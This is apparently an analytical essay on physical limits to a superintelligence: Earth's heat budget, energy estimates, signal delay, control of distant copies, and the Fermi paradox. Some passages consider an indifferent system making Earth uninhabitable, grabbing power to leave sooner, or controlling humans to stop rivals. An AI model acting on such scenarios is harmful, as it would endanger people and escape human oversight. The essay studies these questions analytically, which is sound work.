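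Human energy use is now much too small to have this effect. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over the planet, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. The budget is about 60 times present energy use, so using all of it would directly heat the planet almost as strongly as those gases do.

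Data centres use only a small part of that energy. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 55 gigawatts on average. The budget is 22,000 times larger, so their consumption would have to double between 14 and 15 times to reach it. The IEA expects consumption to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is nearly one doubling in five years. At that pace, data centres would reach the budget in a little over 70 years. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and if consumption by all data centres kept growing at that rate, it would reach the budget in about 25 years.

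At the Landauer limit, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts could power about 4 × 10³⁵ bit erasures per second. Converting this number into human brains gives a sense of its size. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that a single arithmetic operation erases between tens and a few hundred bits. The table uses 100 bits per operation.

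| Efficiency of the computers | Brains' worth of computing within the budget |
|---|---|
| AI chips of about 2023 | 100 billion |
| The human brain (20 watts) | 60 trillion |
| The Landauer limit | 400 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁷) |

The figure for AI chips is based on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips that draws about 10 kilowatts. The physicist Dan Roberts describes this server in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ simple calculations per second, so ten of them would match the estimate for a brain. The budget could run about a trillion of these chips.

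Nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs, and published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. The middle row doesn't depend on those estimates, since it only divides the budget by the power a brain uses. Human-level thinking is physically possible on 20 watts, because human brains do it. A system no more efficient than a brain could do as much computing as 60 trillion people, or about 7,500 times the present population, while warming the planet by a couple of degrees.

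Roberts finds a more fundamental limit, since about 10³⁷ AI chips in one place would collapse into a black hole. He is right that no AI can have unbounded computing power. But he doubts that this limit would stop an AI from doing science, and the same doubt applies to the much lower limit that heat sets on Earth.

### Why solar power heats the planet less

The budget is a limit on heat, and some ways of generating electricity produce more heat than others. A nuclear power station turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. The rest escapes at the plant, and the electricity becomes heat when used, so each joule of electricity adds about three joules of heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A fusion plant that made electricity from steam would add about as much. Pueyo (2018) points out in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that even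 fusion would eventually run into this limit, and so would solar power beamed down from space, because it brings in energy that would have missed Earth.

Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the surface would have reflected, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight would add only 0.3 joules of heat for each joule they supplied.

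They call this a lower bound, and real panels can add much more heat. Suppose a panel turns 25% of sunlight into electricity and stands on pale sand that reflects 30 percentage points more light than the panel does. For every 100 joules of sunlight, the panel supplies 25 joules of electricity and adds 30 joules of heat, or 1.2 joules of heat per joule of electricity. That is still less than half as much as nuclear power adds. Over the open ocean, which is about as dark as the panels, the extra heat would be close to zero.

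A system that put its panels at sea could therefore exceed the budget without overheating the planet. However, generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts at 25% efficiency under average sunlight would take about 26 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of North America. If the system covered the entire planet with ideal black panels, Earth would absorb all the sunlight it intercepts and warm by about 27 K in Balbi and Lingam's model. Most plants would die from lack of light before the planet warmed that much.

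### Would a superintelligence need more energy than Earth can supply?

The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that heat budgets like these are beside the point because a superintelligence would need far too much energy to exist at all. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate its power with what they call the Erasi equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

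E_brain is the power of one human brain, taken to be 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to beat, and s is the required margin. The calculation uses 8 billion for G, since people accomplish most things together, and 3 for s, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

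The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. They scale this up to a human brain, correct for the slow speed, and get an f of 2.7 × 10¹³. The equation then gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. A system that had to beat only one person would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

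The paper's calculation contains an error. Its figures of 2.7 gigawatts for a simulated human brain and 12 watts for a real one give a ratio of about 225 million before the correction for speed, but the paper uses 900 million. Fixing this cuts the results to about a quarter, but they are still enormous.

The main problem is using the simulation to measure how much computing a brain does. The Blue Brain computer performs long calculations to work out how the voltage in each part of a neuron changes. A neuron doesn't have to calculate its voltage, so the amount of arithmetic measures how hard it is to imitate a cell in detail, not how much of that detail matters for thinking. Similarly, working out the path of every electron in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, even though adding two numbers takes far less computing.

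Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation, and they don't think clever programming can reduce that amount. They also doubt that success at writing text or playing chess is much evidence of general intelligence. On their figures, though, one human brain's worth of computing would take nearly 6,000 times the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Software running in those data centres already writes, translates and programs for hundreds of millions of people. Even if that isn't general intelligence, much of this work used to require human brains, and it takes far less energy than the Blue Brain comparison would suggest.

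The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling, recently by at least a factor of ten each year. That rate can't last, and more demanding uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Even so, an estimate based on one simulation on one generation of computers is a poor guide to how much energy later machines will need.

Estimates of the power a computer would need to match a human mind differ by a factor of nearly a billion. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) discusses an earlier argument that it would need more than 10 terawatts, half of what humanity uses. The chip figures in the table above imply about 12 kilowatts. The 2016 paper adds that concern about superintelligence doesn't depend on its arriving soon, so an argument from today's energy requirements would at most show that there is more time to prepare.

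The Erasi equation is more useful for estimating how inefficient a superintelligence could be without overheating Earth. A system that met Stiefel and Coggan's standard, three times the capability of all humanity, would need about 290 gigawatts if it were as efficient as human brains (f = 1). That is five times what data centres used in 2025. Within the heat budget, f could be as high as 4,000, so computers could use thousands of times as much energy as brains do and still meet that standard on Earth. Stiefel and Coggan argue that current kinds of chips are unsuited to building a superintelligence, but they don't claim that one is impossible in principle. They suggest that machines modelled more closely on biology might succeed.

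### How long could energy use keep growing?

Exponentially growing energy use soon reaches a fixed limit. Balbi and Lingam conclude that if any technological civilisation on an Earth-like planet increased its energy use by 1% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years from when the growth began. They consider two thresholds. Warming of 6 K might be enough to collapse global biodiversity. Warming of 42 K would bring the surface to about 330 K (57 °C), and the planet could begin losing its water to space.

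The warming in their model follows from the same energy balance as the 1% budget:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q / Q_sun)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the surface temperature before the extra heat (288 K), Q is the heat from machines, and Q_sun is the sunlight the planet absorbs. The table applies the formula to their two thresholds, as well as to the 1% budget and to 12 K of warming, at which heat stress might make large areas unlivable for humans and other mammals. It assumes that all the energy comes from sources such as fusion, which add all their heat to the planet.

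| Warming in the formula | Machine heat, as share of absorbed sunlight | Years until human energy use gets there, at 2% growth | Years until data centres get there, at 17% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1% | 206 | 64 |
| 6 K | 9% | 315 | 77 |
| 12 K | 18% | 351 | 82 |
| 42 K | 72% | 422 | 91 |

Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, according to Balbi and Lingam, and data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Neither rate is a forecast, but at 17% growth, going from the 1% budget to 12 K of warming would take only 18 years. A system that waited for obvious damage before slowing down would therefore have little time left.

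Starting from their figure for energy use in 1800 and assuming 1% annual growth, the formula gives about 970 years to reach 6 K of warming and 1,180 years to reach 42 K, so their thousand years is a reasonable round number. They also calculate that a civilisation could use at most about 10¹⁵ watts before its planet became uninhabitable, but this maximum looks like a mistake, because their own formula gives only 0.6 K of warming at that power.

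The formula also overestimates how much machine heat Earth could take at high temperatures, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because it leaves out feedbacks. Climate models suggest that if Earth absorbed roughly 10 to 20% more energy, water vapour would trap heat faster than the planet could get rid of it, and the oceans would eventually boil. Machine heat would trigger this long before it reached the 72% in the table.

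A superintelligence could raise the limit somewhat without leaving Earth. Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and reflecting 1% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs would offset the heat of the whole budget. Removing all the greenhouse gases that people have added would make room for another 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts. But these measures would allow only a few more doublings. Burying the computers wouldn't help in the long run, because their heat would eventually reach the surface. The oceans could absorb heat for a while, since even 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take about 150 years to warm all their water by one degree.

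Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a growing civilisation: it can destroy itself, stop increasing its energy use or move that use into space. A superintelligence that doesn't need a living planet and is indifferent to humans might instead let Earth warm far past the point where they could survive, since chips can work at temperatures that would kill people.

### Leave, or let Earth overheat

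For a long time, a system that could never leave Earth would gain more computing by improving its computers than by letting the planet get hotter. Going from the efficiency of the AI chips in the earlier table to the Landauer limit would multiply its computing by about four million without producing more heat. Letting machine heat rise from 1% of absorbed sunlight to just below the level that would boil the oceans would multiply it by only 10 or 20. Such a system could become far more capable than all of humanity while keeping the planet habitable.

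That restraint would limit the system more once further improvements to its computers were hard to find. The system could also have reason to abandon it much earlier if it wanted energy for something other than computing, such as refining metal or moving rock, because computing closer to the Landauer limit would not reduce the energy those tasks need. For an indifferent system with an unbounded goal, even a tenfold gain would be worth making Earth uninhabitable for people. Its remaining reason for restraint would be if it needed a cool planet itself, as Lovelock thought machines would.

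A growing system would gain far more by leaving Earth than by overheating it. The Sun's total output is about 300 billion times the 1% budget, and heat released in space doesn't warm the planet. A system that could leave would therefore have a strong reason to move its computing off Earth. Until it could leave, it might have a reason to use as much power on Earth as it could, particularly if that helped it leave sooner.

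## Would the speed of light keep a fast mind on one planet?

Computers spread around the Sun could use far more energy than computers on Earth, but they would wait longer for one another's messages. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, and even a superintelligence probably couldn't get around this. Reiss and Feng (2025) note in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that faster-than-light travel would require either enormous amounts of exotic matter or changes to the theory of gravity. A warp drive would need exotic matter that was already moving faster than light.

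Signal delay might keep a superintelligence on Earth if it thought so fast that distant places were of little use to it. It might also stay because it was unwilling to send out machines it couldn't supervise.

### Distance in a fast mind's own time

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, while transistors can switch billions of times per second, so a machine organised like a brain could in principle think about a million times faster than a person. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage from the 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a sped-up computer copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, the copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

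Everything outside such a mind would seem slower by the same factor. If a mind thinks s times faster than a person, a signal that travels a distance d at speed c takes

t = s × d / c

in the mind's own time.

| One-way message | Actual delay | For a mind 10,000 times faster | For a mind 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a 100-metre building by fibre | 0.5 microseconds | 0.005 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
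| Halfway around Earth by fibre | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3.6 hours | 15 days |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 3 weeks to 5 months | 6 to 42 years |
| Earth to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 42,000 years | 4.2 million years |

According to The Space Review, the signal delay to Mars would turn a conversation between people into correspondence. For the fastest mind in the table, even sending a question to the Moon and getting an answer would seem to take a month.

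These delays limit the size of a single mind if its parts have to keep consulting each other. Suppose each part needs a reply within a tenth of a second of the mind's own time. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance between the parts is

L = c × 0.1 s / 2s

where the s in the denominator is again the mind's speed relative to a person. At human speed, L is 15,000 kilometres, which is larger than Earth. At 10,000 times human speed it is 1.5 kilometres, and at a million times it is 15 metres. The fastest mind in the table would have to fit inside a large house.

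One can argue from such figures that fast minds would expand by improving the hardware they have nearby rather than by spreading through space. When messages took months to cross a continent, languages and customs drifted apart. Much faster thinking would make signals between distant parts of a system seem just as slow, and those parts might drift apart too. An expedition to another star would also take decades or centuries to produce anything, while better chips might double the system's capacity in a year or two.

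### Hanson's crowded cities

The economist Robin Hanson makes an economic version of this argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of "ems", computer models of scanned human brains. Ems typically run about 1,000 times faster than people. They can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres of each other, which agrees with the formula above.

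According to Hanson's essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015), doubling a city's population tends to raise productivity per person by about 10%, but it also raises congestion costs per person by 34%. Brain emulations (ems) would cause much less congestion because they could meet without moving their hardware. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few very dense cities, or perhaps a single gigantic one, with cooling pipes filling about half its volume.

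To an em (an emulated human mind) running at 1,000 times human speed, a nine-month flight to Mars would feel like 750 years. Hanson thinks ems would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, so the flight would outlast an em's career. He concludes that slow transport would hugely discourage space travel.

Fast economic growth would further discourage space travel. Hanson estimates that an economy of brain emulations might double every month. An investor who could double her money every month at home would want a nine-month trip to return at least 512 times (2⁹) its cost.

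This is a good reason to expect ems to stay on Earth at first, but growth at that rate would soon reach Earth's limits. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, it would rise from humanity's present consumption to the 1% heat budget in only six months. Hanson accepts that land and raw materials on Earth would eventually run out, and he infers from past trends that the em era might last only a year or two. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that ems would leave the rest of Earth to humans "at least for a while". Once growth on Earth slowed, a space project would no longer need such a large return to be worthwhile.

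### Why delay wouldn't prevent expansion

A superintelligence might not mind waiting for a message. It could work on something else, pause, or think more slowly until the message arrived. Hanson says the cost of running an em (an emulated human brain) is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a person to a million times faster. The same hardware could therefore run one very fast mind or many slower ones. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would experience the 4.2-year delay to the nearest star as a day and a half.

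Delay also matters much less for energy than for conversation. A power beam from a solar collector near Mercury would take 5 to 12 minutes to reach Earth, but power would then arrive continuously, so the delay would not reduce the supply. The collector would need to do little more than point in the right direction, so it could tolerate slow commands. NASA has operated the Voyager 1 probe at distances where each command takes most of a day to arrive.

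If computers on Earth produced as much heat as the planet could handle, any more would have to go elsewhere. Signals to and from them would take longer, but many calculations don't need a quick reply. For example, a computer near Mercury could test a million designs for a machine and send back the best one. The superintelligence could keep one fast mind in a central location and distribute work like this to computers around the Sun.

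The centre wouldn't have to be on Earth either. Signal delay gives a fast mind a reason to keep its parts close together, but a large station near the Sun could hold them just as well, and its waste heat wouldn't overheat Earth's oceans. Moving there might be easy once the hardware was ready. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) cites estimates that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes of information and that DNA can store hundreds of petabytes per gram. At that density, a mind a thousand times larger than a human one would fit in a few grams.

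The argument that better chips are a better investment than space travel works only while chips can keep improving. If efficiency doubled every two years, ordinary computers would reach the Landauer limit 22 doublings, or 44 years, after the AI chips of 2023. Moving from Earth's heat budget to the Sun's total output would allow another 38 doublings of computing power. Reversible computers could extend the improvement on Earth, but a system could develop them and expand into space too, since a 100-tonne seed factory would take only a tiny share of a planet's resources.

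### Could it trust distant copies?

Control is a more serious obstacle. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question from a website about inventing fictional worlds, describes a cautious superintelligence called the Ruler. The Ruler can't respond quickly to surprises far away, so it needs local deputies to make decisions there. Larger and more complicated operations need more intelligent deputies. But any deputy about as intelligent as a human might eventually build its own superintelligence, just as humans built the Ruler.

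The Ruler might also lose track of what its deputies were doing. Encryption could stop an enemy from faking their messages, but the enemy could still jam them. By expanding, the Ruler would risk everything it had for gains that might take millions of years, so it would stay within the region it could supervise directly and stop anyone else from leaving. This would also help explain why nobody has seen aliens.

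High speed makes supervision harder. Sandberg (2018) lists loss of control among the drawbacks of speeding up processes, because people may be unable to follow fast changes and the processes may lose synchronization. A superintelligence could have the same problem with its own copies. A message to Mars and back takes between 6 and 45 minutes, during which a copy there running at a million times human speed would have the equivalent of 11 to 85 human years to think unsupervised.

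The system could avoid much of this by running its distant copies slowly. Suppose the copy on Mars ran at human speed while its supervisor on Earth ran a million times faster. The copy would have at most 45 minutes of thinking time between sending a report and receiving a reply. The supervisor could spend nearly two years of its own time studying the report and delay the reply by only a minute. This would work well in the solar system, but a copy at the nearest star would still have more than eight years to think before each reply arrived.

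### Would separated colonies fight?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for human colonies. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. In a summary for Nautilus, Torres predicts that people on different worlds would alter their bodies, minds and cultures until they could hardly understand each other. Each group would struggle to tell whether a neighbour's weapons were for defence or attack. If it armed itself in response, it would frighten the neighbour, even if both wanted peace, which is a problem political scientists call the security dilemma.

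A government can protect frightened neighbours from each other on Earth, but Torres thinks no government could do so across interstellar distances. For example, a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, which is 20.4 light-years away, and its report would take another 20 years to come back. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace, because with perhaps billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to strike back at. A civilisation that feared a future attack might also strike first.

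The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) that Torres treats very different delays as if they were the same. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those of ancient empires. He argues that only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. But his categories assume minds that think at roughly human speed. For a mind a million times faster, Mars would be as remote as the farthest province of an ancient empire.

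Ćirković's strongest argument is that interstellar war would be extremely difficult and hardly worth the effort. An invader would have to bring its forces across light-years, while the defenders would have supplies nearby and could concentrate their forces where needed. The defenders could also destroy most of what the invader wanted, and the invader could instead go to one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) adds that isolated colonies have little to fight about if they don't depend on the same resources. Ćirković points out that people on Earth may also become much more diverse, and they could reach their enemies far more easily.

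Ćirković is less convincing when he predicts that machine civilisations would be more peaceful because aggression comes from natural selection. Machines could have instrumental reasons to fight even without inherited aggressive urges. He himself argues later in the paper that a system devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and leave more descendants. That is also a kind of selection, and it could favour systems good at conflict.

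The defender's advantage may also be smaller within the solar system. *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* discusses Forrest Landry's argument that Earth and a Mars colony would diverge in culture and technology until one had a reason to attack first. According to a reply it quotes, the defenders could see an approaching fleet well in advance, but perhaps not weapons moving at nearly the speed of light.

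A disloyal copy near the Sun would be much more dangerous to a superintelligence on Earth than a copy at another star. If the nearby copy controlled a complete Dyson swarm, it would have vastly more power than anything on Earth. The original system could reduce this danger by moving to the swarm. Staying on Earth would be a poor way to keep control if most of the solar system's power was elsewhere.

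### Keeping copies loyal

Copying errors are unlikely to be a problem. A system could attach a 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the data, to each copy of its software. Random damage to the software would go undetected only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. A copy that detected damage could repair itself from a backup.

Learning is harder to control. Hanson points out that a copy of an em starts with the same memories and habits as the original, but their experiences differ from then on. He still expects copies of the same person to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do.

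Whether copies of a superintelligence could trust each other would depend partly on their goal. If the goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, every copy could contribute. But if each copy wanted a reward for itself, even perfect copies would have conflicting interests.

A superintelligence that improved itself would face a related problem without leaving Earth, since each new version could have different goals. If it knew how to preserve its goals through such changes, it would have much of what it needed to make trustworthy copies. But an older version could watch a new one on Earth more closely than it could watch a distant copy, and could shut it down if something went wrong.

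*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes supervising colonies without relying on messages from home by putting a superintelligent guardian on every probe that leaves the solar system. The guardian would always remain powerful enough to overrule the rest of the colony. It would check how the colonists used their computers and let new probes leave only if they carried guardians too. The proposal is meant for a civilisation that wants to prevent wars and other disasters on a galactic scale, but a superintelligence could use the same method to keep its own deputies under control.

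The guardians would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties might eventually make them so, but would probably oppose the idea if strong guarantees turned out to be impossible. A bug in one design would affect every colony that used it. Using several designs would keep one bug from disabling all the guardians, but would make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If ten designs each had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be nearly 10%.

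The risk of losing control also grows with the number of colonies. If one colony in a million escaped control, a system with a hundred colonies around the Sun would probably never lose one, but a system that settled 100 billion stars could expect to lose about 100,000. The need for control is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid settling the galaxy than to stay on Earth.

A cautious system could also send machines too simple to rebel. Solar collectors and mining robots don't need to understand the system's plans, and the Ruler in the original argument could allow probes and limited operations in the solar system. Even colonising a galaxy might not require intelligent governors. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) presents an algorithm that plans the colonisation of a galaxy before the first probe leaves. Probes starting near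 the centre of the Milky Way and travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every site in about 500,000 years, if they spent relatively little time at each stop.

Machines that follow fixed plans may meet situations that nobody anticipated. A self-copying factory would have to deal with unfamiliar rock and unexpected breakdowns, so it would need some intelligence, but not necessarily the general intelligence to design a superintelligence. Near the Sun, it could send the hardest problems home and wait a few minutes for an answer.

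### The danger of letting a rival leave first

Staying on Earth would also be risky if another system might leave. If factories in space doubled every year, a rival with a ten-year head start would have about a thousand times as much industry there as a system that started with the same seed. The Ruler could prevent this only by controlling everyone else who might build or launch such a factory, including humans. A superintelligence that couldn't do so might decide an imperfectly loyal copy in space was safer than an independent competitor there.

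Forethought worries that civilisations afraid of losing resources to rivals could enter a wasteful race, using up the energy of stars to make their probes slightly faster. A system might prefer to expand slowly and carefully but still hurry because others could claim the best places first.

Competition from another star would leave even less room for delay. If a rival at distance D starts expanding towards Earth at speed v, light from the launch takes D/c to arrive and the probes take D/v. The warning time is therefore

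D/v − D/c

If a rival 100 light-years away launched probes at 75% of the speed of light, they would arrive 33 years after the light from their launch, but at 99% they would arrive only one year after it. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) finds that the first civilisation to expand has an increasingly overwhelming advantage if speeds above about 75% of light's are practical. A superintelligence that waited to expand until it saw a competitor could be too late to claim much of the surrounding universe.

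### Colonies that could never send anything home

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a light signal leaving Earth today can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away. Olson treats this distance, R_max, as a limit on the total distance that the journey and all later messages can cover.

Suppose probes spread outwards at an average speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light. While a probe travels to a galaxy at distance R, light could cover a distance of R/v. Each signal between the new colony and home then uses up another R. If exactly n signals can pass between them, one after another, before the budget runs out,

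R/v + nR = R_max

and therefore R = v × R_max / (1 + nv). Distances here are measured as they are today, to leave out the stretching of space. With n = 0, a probe can travel out to v × R_max but its colony can never signal home. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of the settled volume from which at least n signals can pass is

1 / (1 + nv)³

The table gives the results for several speeds.

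| Speed of expansion, as share of light's | Volume that can never signal home | Volume that can signal home and receive an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 83% | 6% |
| 99% | 87% | 4% |

As travel speed approaches the speed of light, the share of reachable space from which no signal can ever return home approaches seven-eighths. To those at home, settling this region would be much like settling the inside of a black hole.

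Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence whose goals concerned only its home planet would have reasons to collect resources throughout the universe. It could use them to calculate better plans for the planet or to build stronger defences around it. Olson replied that resources bring no benefit if they are so far away that a signal from them could never reach home. Since colonisation itself uses resources, a system that cared only about Earth would presumably stop before reaching that region.

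It could still benefit from the remaining eighth, which would be a sphere about 8.3 billion light-years in radius if it expanded at nearly the speed of light. The benefits would be very small near the edge, where a colony could send home at most one message after it was established. Closer colonies would be more useful because they could communicate more. Olson calculates that about 2,770 successive signals could pass between the Milky Way and NGC 300, a galaxy six million light-years away, but only about 70 between the Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. Cosmic expansion sets no such limit within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together. The Sun is only eight light-minutes from Earth, so even a superintelligence that cared about nothing beyond Earth could use almost all of the Sun's output.

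How far other systems would expand depends on whether their goals require staying in contact with home. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) notes that a civilisation that values only knowledge shared among all its members would gain much less from expanding far beyond its own supercluster. A system that wanted as many digits of pi as possible, even if nobody at home ever learned them, could have a reason to settle even places from which no signal could ever return.

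Olson adds that expansion could continue without a central plan if each new colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. It could continue even if the colonies' goals changed over time, as long as some still wanted to expand. The original superintelligence might lose control of its distant descendants, but that wouldn't reverse the expansion.

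## Does the empty sky show that such systems stay at home?

If superintelligences can leave their home planets and usually have reasons to, one might already have reached Earth. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and by most estimates settling it would take around ten million years. Yet nobody has found any trace of such a system. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox because the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

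Perhaps superintelligences arise often but stay at home because of some obstacle or preference that people haven't thought of. The empty sky would then be a reason to doubt that a superintelligence from Earth would expand. That reason is stronger the more such systems we would expect to have arisen.

Let N be the average number of systems that would have reached us by now if superintelligences expand. If the galaxy has S stars, each has a chance of about N / S of having produced one. The chance that none of them did is

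(1 − N / S)^S ≈ e^(−N)

If superintelligences always stay at home, the sky is certain to be empty. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, an empty sky multiplies the odds that they stay at home by 1 / e^(−N), or e^N. The table shows how this changes an initial 10% probability that they stay at home.

| N | Chance of an empty sky if they expand | Belief that they stay at home, after seeing an empty sky |
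|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.96% |

Nobody knows N. Suppose the same person thinks N is equally likely to be 5 or 0.01. The empty sky then raises their probability that superintelligences stay at home from 10% to only 18%, but their probability that superintelligences are rare from 50% to 90%. In general, if q is the chance that such systems are too rare to have reached us, the empty sky can multiply the odds that they stay at home by at most about 1 / q.

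Even a large N would be evidence only about travel between stars. A superintelligence could leave its planet, surround its star with solar collectors and go no further, and in most of the galaxy, we wouldn't have noticed it. Astronomers have searched for such swarms and found none, but only in our neighbourhood, which is a small part of the Milky Way. The empty sky therefore provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence could be confined to a planet.

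### How common should they be?

Estimates of the number of civilisations usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the time a civilisation remains detectable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

They give a simplified example with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together and make the product tiny.

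The real uncertainty is much wider, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors centre their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of a factor of 10⁵⁰. Their model gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but a median of 0.32. It gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

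If q is 38%, the empty sky could raise a 10% belief that superintelligences stay at home to 23% at most. (The 52% figure doesn't apply, because the Drake equation counts only civilisations that exist now, and one that died out long ago could still have sent machines here.) The factor of 10⁵⁰ is a matter of judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined other researchers' published guesses, they still found a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With that figure for q, the 10% belief could rise to about 53% at most.

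They also calculated which beliefs the silence should change most. If no civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the median estimate for the share of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the estimate for how long civilisations last hardly changes. The share of planets with life changes most because it was the factor people knew least about. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible.

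There are reasons to think life is common. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury point out that life appeared early in Earth's history and that the median Earth-like planet is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than ours. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* cites a survey of 521 astrobiologists in which 87% agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely.

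Life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems. Intelligent observers may take billions of years to evolve, so they would mostly find themselves on planets where life began early, even if life almost never begins. The survey also covered life of any kind, which could be common even if civilisations were very rare.

### Every observer starts out in an empty place

Humans could not have evolved on a planet that machines had already taken apart. Hanson and three co-authors build this into a model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call civilisations "loud" or "grabby" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they lack at least one of these traits.

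The model is meant to explain why humans have appeared so early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so one might expect most civilisations to arise long after ours. But if grabby civilisations eventually fill the universe, new ones can arise only before that happens, so anyone who sees an empty sky must live early. On this account, the empty sky is what one would expect to see before the grabby civilisations arrive, and is not evidence that they stay at home.

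How much of their expansion we should be able to see depends on its speed. A civilisation that began expanding t years ago would be visible if it started within a distance ct, and would have reached us if it started within vt. Of all the civilisations whose light has had time to reach us, the share that have not yet arrived is

1 − (v / c)³

if one ignores the expansion of space. At half the speed of light this is 88%, so the sky should show plenty of expanding civilisations if they are common. At 99% of the speed of light it is only 3%. Nearly every civilisation we could have seen would already be here, and we wouldn't exist to look for it.

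Whether an unsettled Earth counts as evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. The Self-Indication Assumption, which *That is not dead which can eternal lie* discusses, is that we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all possible observers. A theory then gains support if it predicts more observers like us. Expansion would leave only a fraction e^(−N) of planets free for such observers, so the original calculation still holds. People who reject the assumption can answer that every naturally evolved observer has an unsettled home planet, whatever N is, so finding ourselves on one isn't evidence about N.

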